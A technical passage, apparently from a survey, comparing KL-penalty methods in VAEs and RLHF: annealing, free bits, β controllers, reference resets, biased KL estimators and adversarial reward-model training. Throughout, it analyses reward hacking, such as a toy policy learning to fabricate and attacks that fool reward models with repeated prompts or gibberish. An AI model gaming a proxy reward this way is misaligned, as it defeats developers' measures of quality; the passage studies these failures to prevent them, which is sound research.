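Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues trained a VAE on sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). In most early runs the KL term fell to zero, which is posterior collapse. Their remedy, KL annealing, starts the penalty weight at zero and raises it smoothly to 1:

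average of log p(x|z) − β(t) × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with β(t) rising from 0 to 1.

While β, the weight on the KL penalty, is near zero, the inference network can put information into the latent variable z with almost no penalty, and the decoder can learn to use it. "Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space" raised β gradually during training. The KL rose sharply at first, dropped when the penalty took hold, and then slowly rose again. The paper also tried hiding random words from the decoder, which made z more useful.

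The benefit was modest. z carried about 2 nats per newspaper sentence, and the test loss was 101 nats, compared with 100 for a language model with no latent variable. When the decoder couldn't see the previous words at all, z carried 15 nats and lowered the loss from 135 to 125.

Free bits, from *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (Kingma, Salimans and colleagues, 2016), changes the form of the penalty. It divides the latent dimensions into groups and gives each group an allowance of λ nats:

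average of log p(x|z) − sum over groups of max(λ, KL of the group).

When a group's KL divergence is below the allowance λ, the penalty is constant, so its gradient is zero and it does not push the group towards the prior. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, values of λ from 0.125 to 2 nats improved the model by more than 0.1 bits per pixel.

The β-VAE of Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) keeps β constant but usually sets it above 1. The goal is for each latent dimension to control one property of an image, such as position or size. Higgins and colleagues tested this by using a simple classifier to identify which property a set of image pairs had in common. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 99% of the time with a β-VAE and 62% with an ordinary VAE. They derived β as the multiplier that enforces an upper limit on the KL. A penalty weight in RLHF relates to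 a KL budget in the same way.

### Controllers

A fixed β doesn't determine the KL that a run ends up with, so several methods adjust β automatically.

GECO, from *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018), sets a target for the reconstruction error. It minimises the KL subject to that target, with a multiplier on the reconstruction term that grows while the error is too high and shrinks when it is low enough. ControlVAE (Shao, Yao and colleagues, 2020) sets a target for the KL itself. If e is the target minus the measured KL, then

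β = K_p / (1 + exp(e)) − K_i × (sum of past values of e) + β_min,

where K_p and K_i are positive constants. A KL below the target lowers β, which gives the latent variable room to recover. In the text experiments the KL settled at the chosen value, whereas annealing could still end in collapse.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had already used a controller in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, one of the first papers on RLHF for language models. After each batch it applies the rule

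error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

This controller changes β by at most 2% per batch. Training starts at a KL of zero, where the error is at its lower limit, so β halves about every 34 batches until the KL nears the target. If the KL then overshoots the target by 20% or more, β takes 35 batches to double.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, needed a faster controller. They compared models with up to 405 billion parameters, and a single β gives different divergences at different sizes. They fixed the KL at 0.15 and used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method in engineering. Apart from some smoothing, the rule is

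β = 5 × excess + 0.01 × accumulated excess + 50 × rate of increase,

where the excess is the measured KL minus 0.15, and β never goes below 0.05.

The KL stayed close to the target, but keeping it there required large changes in β. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, β ranged from the floor of 0.05 to 7.76, with a median of 0.13. Given the constants in the rule, a β of 7.76 means the KL briefly exceeded its target by roughly 1.4, an excess of about nine times the target. Fixing β at the median would have given little protection during that spike. In four other runs with the same model, β never went above 0.47.

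A controller regulates only the distance from the reference, which can guarantee little about what the model writes. In one run by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The KL term still kept the model's output close to natural language, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text.

### The same controls from opposite starting points

Researchers training a VAE start β at zero or lower it to let the KL grow, because a KL of zero is a failure. RLHF starts with a KL of zero, since the policy equals the reference, and the danger is that the KL grows, so developers usually hold β constant or lower it once the policy has improved.

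KL annealing in its original form would therefore be a poor choice for RLHF. In the three-response example, a policy trained to convergence at β = 0 always fabricates. Raising β to 8 afterwards lowers the optimal policy's fabrication rate to 1.8%, but a policy that has almost stopped producing the other two responses gets very little gradient towards them.

ControlVAE lowers β to stop a latent variable from losing information. In RLHF, the same rule lowers β whenever the policy has not used its full KL budget, which encourages it to use the rest. A rule that only raises β above some floor would be safer for a developer who wants to keep the KL below a limit. A version of GECO for RLHF would fix the proxy reward and minimise the KL needed to reach it. Its optimum belongs to the same family π*, but the developer chooses how much reward is enough instead of how far the policy may move from the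 reference policy.

Free bits would transfer least well. The objective for a policy would be

average of r(x,y) − β × max(λ, KL(π ‖ π_ref)),

which lets the policy move λ nats from the reference without any penalty. In a VAE, the only thing that an allowance can buy is better reconstruction, and since the data are fixed, better reconstruction is a real improvement. A policy will spend its allowance on whatever raises the proxy most per nat. In the three-response example, the best use of a 0.16-nat allowance, judged by the proxy, raises the share of fabrications from 1% to 9% and lowers the true reward from 0.27 to 0.18. With 1 nat, the policy fabricates 34% of the time and its true reward is −0.36.

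The closest counterpart to an allowance for each latent group would be an allowance for each token, but this adds up quickly. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer can use 10 nats of KL divergence without penalty. That is enough for a trick found in one in 22,000 of the reference model's answers to appear in every answer.

### Weaker penalties on some tokens

Even with a constant β, the penalty need not be equally strong on every token. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weaken it where the reference is unsure. They multiply each token's penalty by

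[(H_max − H) / H_max]^k,

where H is the entropy of the reference's prediction at that token, H_max is the largest possible entropy, and k is an adjustable exponent. Suppose that there are 20 possible characters and that k is 10. If the reference divides its probability equally between two characters, the token keeps only 7% of its penalty. If the reference gives one character a probability of 99.9%, the token keeps about 96%.

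They tested the idea by training a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers step by step. The model was first trained on worked examples with numbers of up to seven digits, and then on eight-digit numbers with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Most of its mistakes came at a few critical tokens, where it tended to treat the longer number as if it had a familiar length. The reference model's predictions were much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, and an error there always led to a wrong answer. With the weaker penalty, the model learned to get the critical tokens right and kept doing so. With the ordinary penalty, it often returned towards its original predictions, and its accuracy was significantly lower.

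This is good evidence that a uniform penalty can block the few changes a model needs. But the reward in this task was exact, so the model had nothing to exploit. With a learned reward, the tokens where the reference is unsure are also those where a policy can change course with the smallest KL penalty, whether or not the change is an improvement. Banerjee and colleagues' penalty becomes stronger where the reward model is uncertain, so one rule could weaken the penalty on an answer while the other strengthens it. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their weight doesn't help when the reference is confidently wrong, since the penalty then stays at nearly full strength.

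Some training software clips the KL penalty, limiting how much any single token can add. This prevents one extreme token from dominating a batch, but it also removes the gradient above the limit, so a policy that has reached the limit at a token can move further there without further penalty. Clipping therefore removes the extra penalty for very large departures, which are more likely to be exploits than the small departures that free bits leaves unpenalized.

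### Moving the reference

In a reference reset, the developer periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. The penalty falls to zero, and as training continues, it measures divergence from the new reference.

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA method for very long reinforcement learning runs, made resets of the reference policy widely known in the training of reasoning models. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains the reasons for resets and gives a full recipe. As training continues, the KL term can dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates, and a fixed reference penalises useful changes along with harmful ones. A small penalty was still worth keeping because it helped keep the policy's outputs varied.

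The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could already reason at length. The team trained it on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, with β = 0.0001, in eight successive runs that took about 16,000 GPU-hours. They reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Average scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in coding and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the original model often ignored.

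It is hard to tell how much the resets contributed, because each one also cleared the optimiser's state, the running averages that set the size of its steps. Most of the later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of sampled answers or the maximum length. The first two runs used the same settings, so they give the cleanest comparison. When NVIDIA extended the first run without a reset, its score on competitive programming fell sharply. After a reset, validation scores continued to improve, but this could be due to the new reference, the fresh optimiser or both.

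Ackermann and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which a gold reward model scored summaries of Reddit posts. They tuned β separately for each method and reset the reference policy every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summary higher than a reference summary.

| Policy | Before RL | Fixed reference | With resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
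| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With resets, the smaller Pythia model beat the larger one trained with a fixed reference.

k complete rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round at β/k, but Ackermann and colleagues found that resets worked better than lowering β in two experiments with Pythia 1B. The first compared a run with resets and β = 0.3 to a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06, which should match after five rounds. After 1,200 steps, the two had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. The second experiment kept the original reference and lowered β to β/2, β/3 and so on at the points where resets would have happened. This schedule did better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

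Under ideal training, the falling β and the resets have the same optimum at every stage, so the difference must come from the path training takes. A falling β weakens the penalty at each stage for leaving the region the policy has just found, whereas resets keep that penalty strong. Ackermann and colleagues also found that the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own answers late in each round, after the reward had stopped rising. Training was then in a flatter region, which is the kind that gradient regularisation targets directly. In their view, each reset lets the next round begin from that safer region. Longer rounds worked better, as expected under this explanation, but they required much more computation.

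The advantage did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, where resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for the three policy sizes, slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest policy and worse for the other two. When the researchers repeated the whole pipeline twice more for the middle size, resets scored higher only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 38.5%. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and stopped early, which allowed only a few resets. The reward models also had less than a third as many training comparisons as those for the summaries.

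### How training can lose the best answers

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation of why resets help. It measures a policy's coverage by the average number of samples needed to get one of the highest-scoring answers, so a high number means poor coverage. If a policy gives such an answer one time in six, its coverage is 6.

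Their theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO. For any small ε, there is a one-prompt problem where coverage starts at 6 or less but grows to the order of exp(c/√ε), where c is a constant, before the policy gets within ε of the maximum reward. Making ε four times smaller therefore squares the number of samples, and the time needed to recover grows in proportion. This happens with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer, so neither sampling noise nor interference between answers causes it. It also happens at every penalty weight that lets the policy get within ε of the maximum.

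Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of one in six. A second answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of one half, and 100 worthless answers share the remaining third. At the start, training raises the best answer's logit at a rate of 0.064 and the second's at 0.142, because the second answer is three times as common, though its advantage is smaller. The second answer therefore becomes more likely, and every other answer, including the best, becomes less likely.

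With very small steps and no penalty, the probability of the best answer falls to about 1 in 280 before it recovers. Meanwhile, the mean reward rises steadily from 0.62 to 0.90, so the drop isn't visible in the reward curve. If the second answer's reward is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the probability of the best answer falls to about 1 in 6 million.

A KL penalty would not prevent the early decline, because it has no effect at the starting point and becomes noticeable only after the decline has happened. Later it favours answers that have become rarer than under the reference, but this effect, like the reward's, is multiplied by the answer's current probability. When the best answer's probability is one in 280 and β = 0.01, the penalty adds less than 0.0002 to the rate at which that answer's logit rises.

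A much larger β would stop both the decline and the improvement. At β = 0.5, the optimum in this example gives the best answer 27% of the time and has a mean reward of 0.86. Resets avoid this tradeoff. After 20 complete rounds at β = 0.5, each starting from the policy the previous round produced, the best answer has a probability of 95%. In every round, the target is close to the current policy and the best answer becomes more common.

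Huang and colleagues prove that this still works when the rounds are only approximately complete. With T rounds and an initial coverage of C, the final shortfall is at most β log(2C)/T, and on most prompts the best answers always keep at least half of their original probability. However, the proof requires each round to end very close to its target, within two millionths of a nat for C = 6 and T = 20. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so practical runs may do well without meeting it. Developers often take only one to four gradient steps before collecting a new batch, and the researchers suggest that taking more may be worthwhile.

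Their guarantees for complete algorithms, which include simplified forms of PPO and GRPO, assume that the policy adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features and that each answer is a single choice. Under these assumptions, the number of gradient steps grows like 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, which is far below the exponential once ε is small enough. The constants matter at realistic values of ε, and we can't tell from the theorem how often ordinary language-model training runs into such a problem.

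A more basic limitation for alignment is that this theory defines the best answers as those with the highest proxy reward. In the three-response example, that is the fabrication, and a method that preserves coverage would stop training from losing it. The theorem therefore can't explain the higher gold scores in the summarisation runs. It predicts faster progress on the proxy, whereas Ackermann and colleagues found more gold reward at a similar proxy reward. Their explanation fits that result better, though it rests on far less mathematics.

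### Do resets remove the anchor?

The usual argument for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy near a model whose behaviour people already know. After a reset, the objective no longer includes that model.

The objection is correct about the eventual effect of repeated resets. In the three-response example at β = 8, the true reward is lower after three rounds than it was before training, and after eight rounds the policy is the same as after a single round at β = 1. This would be hard to see in the usual logs, because the policy moves only 0.04 nats from its latest reference in the eighth round, although by then it is 1.67 nats from the original model.

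But a fixed reference with a small β is hardly a better anchor than resetting the reference, since it leads to the same policy. The difference is that choosing β for a fixed reference limits the optimum before training starts, while each decision to continue with resets weakens the effective penalty. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop, and a rising proxy reward doesn't help them decide.

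The risk is smaller but remains when a program checks the answers, as in most of NVIDIA's tasks. In the third of the eight runs, answers suddenly became longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop. The team dealt with this by penalising unfinished answers in the reward.

Developers can also reset the reference while limiting how far the policy drifts from the original model. The simplest way is to stop training when the divergence from that model reaches a limit, or to add a second, weaker penalty on that divergence. Elastic Reset, a 2023 method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, resets the policy instead of the reference. It keeps a running average of the policy's parameters and periodically replaces the policy with that average, which pulls it back towards the original model. It then restarts the average from the original model.

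## Experiments on biased estimates that an optimiser can exploit

Every schedule and controller in the previous section relies on an estimate of the KL divergence, because computing it exactly would require an infeasible sum over all possible texts. Such an estimate can fail in two ways. The optimiser may move towards parameters at which the estimate is too favourable, much as a policy moves towards answers that a learned reward overrates. Or the estimate may be right on average while the software computes the wrong gradient from it, so that the model is trained with a different penalty from the one the developer chose. The logged values help to tell these failures apart, because only an exploited estimate drifts away from the true divergence.

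### Minimising a lower bound

Some objectives require lowering the log-likelihood. If training lowers an ELBO instead, it can improve the objective by widening the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. In the two-state example, with the inference network held at 50/50, changing the joint probabilities from 0.24 and 0.06 to 0.90 and 10⁻¹² triples the likelihood, from 0.30 to 0.90, but lowers the ELBO from −1.427 to −13.2. The ELBO falls without limit as the second probability approaches zero.

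Using more samples makes this harder but not impossible. All K samples land on the improbable state with probability 2^(−K). At K = 15, lowering the importance-weighted bound by one nat in this way would require a joint probability of about e^(−32,768). The bound can be easier to lower in models with continuous latent variables, because all the samples may miss the region that matters.

Luo, Beatson and colleagues (2020), in *SUMO*, showed that an optimiser can exploit a biased estimate during training. They fitted a latent-variable model to a target distribution p* by minimising the reverse KL, which includes a term that pushes log p(x) down on the model's own samples. The target was a two-dimensional funnel, in which the spread of one coordinate grows exponentially with the other. They trained the inference network to raise the importance-weighted bound on log p(x) while the generative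 model lowered it, which should have kept the bound close to log p(x). With a small number of importance samples, K, the estimated divergence still diverged to minus infinity. A true KL divergence is never negative, so the optimiser was exploiting the gap between the bound and log p(x). A large enough K prevented this but required much more computation.

Their other experiment is closer to RLHF. A policy chose values for 100 or 500 binary variables to maximise a function with random weights, plus a bonus for entropy, the average of −log p(x). Up to a constant, this is the KL-penalised objective with a uniform reference policy. The bonus substantially improved the policies overall. But a latent-variable policy trained on the importance-weighted bound did no better than one that chose each variable independently, so the latent variable did not help. Without the bonus, training on the bound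 worked reasonably well, which surprised the researchers.

SUMO, their alternative, estimates the log-likelihood without bias. If L_k is the importance-weighted bound with k samples, then

log p(x) = L₁ + (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂) + …

SUMO stops an infinite sum of differences at a random point and divides each term by the probability of reaching it. For example, it computes the fiftieth term in only one run out of 50 and then multiplies it by 50. A run computes about five terms on average. Policies trained with SUMO worked with and without the entropy bonus, though they converged more slowly than those trained on the bound.

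Removing the bias increases the variance, because rare runs contribute very large values. Luo and colleagues could prove that the variance is finite only for stopping rules that need infinite computation on average. In ordinary likelihood training, they had to clip very large gradients to compete with the importance-weighted bound, and the clipping brought back some bias. Even then, the gain was small. With an average of 15 samples, the test loss on MNIST was 84.71 nats, compared with 84.89 for the bound. Removing the bias matters far more when the objective pushes the bound down.

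### Estimating the KL penalty

An ordinary language model computes the log-probability of a response exactly, so there is no gap to widen, but the choice of KL estimator still matters. For a response y drawn from the policy, let w = π_ref(y)/π(y). Practitioners use three estimators:

K1 = −log w

K2 = (log w)²/2

K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the log of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's. K3 adds w − 1 to K1, where w is the reference's probability divided by the policy's. Because w averages 1 over the policy's responses, K3 has the same average as K1, but it is never negative and usually varies less. K2, which is half the square of K1, is biased. If the policy is 50/50 between two responses and the reference is 80/20, K1 takes the values −0.470 and 0.916, and K3 takes 0.130 and 0.316. Both average 0.223 nats, the true divergence, while K2 averages 0.265.

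An unbiased value does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. Changing the policy's parameters changes the estimate for each response, and it also changes how often each response appears. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

∇KL = average of ∇K + average of K × ∇log π.

Automatic differentiation computes only the left-hand part if developers put the estimator in the loss, and only the right-hand part if they subtract it from the reward, because the software then treats it as a constant.

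Two facts give the result in each case. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero, because it is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The average of w × ∇log π is −∇KL(π_ref ‖ π), the gradient of the forward KL with its sign reversed. It follows that:

- K1 in the reward gives the average of −log w × ∇log π, which is the correct gradient.
- K1 in the loss gives the average of ∇log π, which is zero, so it penalises nothing.
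- K3 in the loss gives the average of (1 − w) × ∇log π, which is the gradient of the forward KL.
- K3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the forward KL.
- K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient, even though its value is biased.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived the results for the loss and found the faulty versions in open-source training software and in the published pseudocode for GRPO, which puts K3 in the loss. In practice, software applies the estimator to each token and sums the results. K3 in the loss then follows the gradient of a forward KL at each token, but with the preceding tokens sampled from the policy instead of the reference. The sum is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

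### Stable, unstable and collapsed runs

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested K1 and K3 in both positions. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using a checker for the final answer and setting β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
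| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at some values |
| K3 in the reward | Correct minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

Using K1 in the loss should have the same effect as using no penalty, and in the stable runs it did. Shah and colleagues suggest that the other runs were unstable because the term adds noise. On each sampled response, the term has the same effect as subtracting β from the advantage. The effect averages out over many samples, but at β = 1 the amount subtracted is as large as the reward for a correct answer.

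Putting K3 in the reward causes collapse because it penalises answers that the policy already gives much less often than the reference does. Suppose the reference gives a good answer 29% of the time and the policy's rate has dropped to 1%. The correct penalty, K1, is −3.37 for that answer, which acts as a bonus and helps to restore it. K3 is 24.6, a large penalty that makes the answer rarer still. This in effect rewards the policy for increasing the forward KL, which grows without limit as the policy abandons an answer the reference still gives. The fault is still a wrong gradient rather than an exploited estimate, because the average of K3 equals the true divergence throughout.

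The bias from using K3 in the loss is harder to notice because training stays stable. At β = 0.05, putting K1 in the reward instead gave Qwen relative accuracy gains of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama the gains were 16% and 4%. Using either estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and these versions also beat K3 in the loss in a further test with Qwen at β = 0.1.

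These results don't show that the correct penalty protects against reward hacking, because the checker was reliable. A larger β lowered accuracy even with the correct gradient, and on a code-reasoning task the run without a penalty did best. A penalty was useful when training used responses from policies several updates old, a common way to speed up large runs. At delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilised training that was otherwise unstable, although no version has an unbiased gradient in that setting.

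### How different is the forward KL?

The forward KL averages over the reference's responses, so it penalises the policy mainly for abandoning them. A rare response can become common at little cost beyond what it displaces. Tang and Munos give the optimal policy under this penalty as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example, the optimum depends heavily on which penalty is in force.

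| β | Fabricated, intended KL | Fabricated, forward KL | True reward, intended KL | True reward, forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.278 | 0.266 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 57.8% | 0.18 | −1.01 |
| 1 | 49.9% | 78.8% | −0.73 | −1.50 |

The choice hardly matters at β = 8, where the policy stays close to the reference, but at β = 2 the policy produces six times as many fabrications with the forward KL. So a developer who tuned β with the correct gradient and then switched to K3 in the loss could lose most of the protection without changing any setting that looks important.

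The forward KL leaves more probability on alternative answers. At β = 0.1, it gives the good answer a probability of 0.7%, compared with about 10⁻¹⁶ under the intended penalty.

Experiments with language models show the same dependence on distance. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar reward at each level of KL. They then trained the model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone, starting from a much larger distance. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress. Tang and Munos suspect that long reinforcement learning runs may also move a model far enough from its reference for the difference to matter.

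A correct gradient is not always the most useful one. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) argue that the KL penalty should not be added to the reward in long reasoning tasks. The correct gradient for whole responses penalises each token for the divergence of every later token, while a token-level penalty counts only that token's divergence. On question-answering with a search engine, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty averaged 10.6%, and ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2%. Zhang and Ba's method computes most of each token's KL exactly, using the 32 most probable tokens, and measures it relative to a moving average of past policies. It reached 42.3% with the forward KL and 36.4% with the reverse KL.

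These results conflict with the recommendation of Shah and colleagues to use unbiased gradients by default. Much longer responses may be one reason, since an unbiased gradient can still be too noisy to help. Zhang and Ba also found that the reverse KL matched the forward KL once they added a term that spreads probability over more tokens, which suggests that the forward KL's advantage came from preserving variety. Neither comparison involved a reward model that the policy could fool, so the best penalty for these tasks may not be the safest for a developer whose reward model can be fooled.

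### When the policy's own likelihood is a bound

Diffusion language models bring back the gap between the ELBO and the exact log-probability. They start from a fully masked response and fill in the tokens over several steps, often many at a time. Filling in the tokens in different orders can produce the same text, so its exact probability is a sum over too many paths to compute. Developers instead estimate an ELBO by masking random parts of the response, measuring how well the model predicts the missing tokens, and averaging the weighted log-probabilities.

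Policy-gradient training multiplies each response's log-probability by its advantage. Training raises the ELBO of responses with positive advantages, which raises a lower bound on their probability, but it lowers the ELBO of responses with negative advantages. In GRPO, every group with unequal rewards includes responses with negative advantages.

Suppose a bad two-token response has a probability of 0.30 whichever token the model fills in first, and that the model picks the order at random. Its ELBO is log 0.30, or −1.204. If training changes the probabilities for the two orders to 0.59 and 0.01, the ELBO drops to −2.566, but the response is as likely as before because the average probability is still 0.30.

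Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, address this with a sandwiched policy gradient, which raises the ELBO of good responses and lowers an upper bound for bad ones. The combined objective is then a true lower bound on the one they want to maximise. Apart from a constant, the upper bound adds up, over the tokens,

(1/α) × log [weighted average over maskings of (probability of the token)^α],

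where α is at least 1. The ELBO takes the logarithm before averaging, so one masking with a tiny probability can drag it down. Here the logarithm comes last, and training has to reduce the probabilities that are high.

The guarantee does not fully hold in practice. Estimating the average from a few maskings biases its logarithm downwards. Wang and colleagues also mix the upper bound with the ELBO for bad responses, to reduce noise and computation. With equal weights, the change in the two-token example would still lower the mixture by 0.68 nats even if the upper bound stayed the same. Compared with the best earlier reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models, their method raised accuracy by 3.6% on GSM8K, 18.4% on the number puzzle Countdown and 27.0% on Sudoku. They also changed how they mask responses during training, so these gains cannot be attributed to the upper bound alone.

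*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, December 2025) uses the ELBO for both good and bad responses, and treats each whole response as one action. The method divides the change in a response's ELBO by the response's length, exponentiates the result to get a probability ratio, and clips that ratio as PPO does. Clipping limits how far a bad response's ELBO can usefully fall on each batch, but the limit is loose, at 57 nats for a 256-token response with a typical clipping range of 0.2. The results show that pushing a lower bound down does not always ruin training. The average score of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, rose from 15.7% to 86.0% on Sudoku and from 18.7% to 81.0% on Countdown.

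Their choice of KL estimator may be part of the reason. They put K2 in the loss, with ELBOs in place of log-probabilities, so the penalty is half the squared difference between the policy's ELBO and the reference's. The penalty grows as the policy's ELBO moves away from the reference's in either direction, and the optimiser cannot push it below zero. K3, which contains an exponential, produced extreme spikes on Sudoku, and the reward stayed low.

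With K1, the reward rose at first and then collapsed to zero, while the estimated KL fell below zero. Ou and colleagues attribute this to K1's zero gradient in the loss, but that result requires exact log-probabilities. When an ELBO replaces them, the average gradient of K1 is minus the gradient of the gap, so minimising K1 widens the gap, as in the funnel experiment. Another possible cause is that the software made eight updates on each batch, since lowering the probabilities of responses from an older policy can also make the estimate negative. Under either explanation, the optimiser was exploiting a biased estimate, because if the penalty had simply had no effect, the average estimate would have stayed at or above zero.

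Neither team reported how the gap changed during training. Ou and colleagues cite evidence that the ELBO is tight in practice, but a bound that is tight in a model trained to raise it can become loose once training starts to lower it. An exploited likelihood estimate should at least be easier to detect than an exploited reward model. If a bad response's ELBO falls but its probability does not, the policy keeps producing it, and the average reward on fresh samples stays low.

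## Experiments with evaluators that change during training

VAE training updates the inference network at every step, so the bound adjusts to changes in the model it evaluates. In standard RLHF, developers fit the reward model once, on comparisons between existing answers, and then freeze it while the policy learns to produce answers that those comparisons may not cover.

### When the inference network lags

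Even in a VAE, the inference network can learn too slowly, which He et al. argue causes posterior collapse. Maximizing the likelihood first leads the model to use z. But while the network still gives nearly the same output for every x, using z creates a large gap between the bound and the log-likelihood. Training can close that gap by making the model ignore z again, which leaves the network with nothing to learn.

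He and colleagues trained a VAE with a one-dimensional latent variable on artificial sequences. For 500 of the sequences, they tracked the true posterior and the inference network's approximation to it. Early in training, the means of the true posteriors spread out, while the inference network's means stayed near zero. The true posteriors then returned to the prior, and the model collapsed.

Their remedy was to update the inference network until the ELBO stopped improving, usually 30 to 100 times, before each update of the generative model. They went back to ordinary training once z stopped gaining information about x, usually within five passes through the data. The table gives the test loss in nats, with the KL from the prior in brackets.

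| Dataset | Model without z | Ordinary VAE | VAE with extra updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo (text) | 328.0 | 329.0 (0.0) | 328.2 (5.6) |
| Yelp (text) | 358.1 | 358.3 (0.0) | 356.9 (3.4) |
| Omniglot (images) | 89.73 | 89.41 (1.5) | 89.05 (2.5) |

The extra updates prevented collapse on both text datasets without changing the objective. The improvement in fit was small. On Yahoo, the VAE beat the model without z only when He and colleagues also used KL annealing, which lowered the loss to 326.7. Annealing alone left the KL at zero on both text datasets. On Yelp, 10 extra updates per step gave a KL of only 1.1 nats, while 30 gave 3.6. Training took 2.2 to 3.7 times as long as for an ordinary VAE.

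### Refreshing the reward model

Updating the reward model during RLHF looks like the same remedy, but it needs more than computation. An inference network can always improve its fit to the current model, because the ELBO is computable. A reward model refitted to its old comparisons would learn nothing about the policy's new answers, so someone has to label those. (A reference reset doesn't help here, since it changes the reference policy and adds no labels.)

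A lag also has opposite effects in the two settings. A slow inference network steers training away from models that use the latent variable z, whereas an outdated reward model can steer training towards unfamiliar answers whose scores are too high.

Labels on the current policy's answers are especially useful for finding such errors. In the three-response example, only 2% of random pairs of answers from the reference contain both a fabrication and another kind of answer, compared with 50% of pairs from the policy trained at β = 1, which fabricates half the time.

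Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, produced new comparisons without human labels. They trained an attacking policy to find answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. They paired each one with an ordinary answer that the target also scored above average, and labelled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

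They also attacked three leading public reward models and asked people to judge the results. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacking policy's answer above the alternative and the judge preferred the alternative. Between 79% and 100% of attacks succeeded, compared with 18% to 24% for answers from ordinary over-optimised policies. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Few people would make these errors, so the automatic labels were mostly safe, but the method can miss an error that both reward models share.

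The main benefit for policy training was stability. In an experiment that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, the retrained reward models greatly reduced hacking but raised the best gold score only slightly. With real preference data, model judges rated policies better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. A developer who could stop an ordinary run at the right moment would therefore gain little from the method, which tripled the computation.

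Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with gold reward on ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation on the attacking policy's answers (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore better for finding extreme errors than for ranking ordinary answers, and penalising it throughout training may mostly add noise.

Robustness to one kind of attack often doesn't extend to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained a reward model against several kinds of attack at once. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer then raised its score 0.03% of the time, down from 2.33%. But an attacker who could keep replacing words in a bad answer still made it outscore the good one in 97% of cases, although this took an average of 83 edits, up from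 49.

They then used the more robust reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. A model judge preferred this policy's answers about 46% of the time, preferred those of a policy trained on the ordinary reward model 39% to 43% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. At the same β, policies trained on the robust reward models tended to have a lower KL divergence from the reference policy, perhaps because they found fewer exploits far from it.

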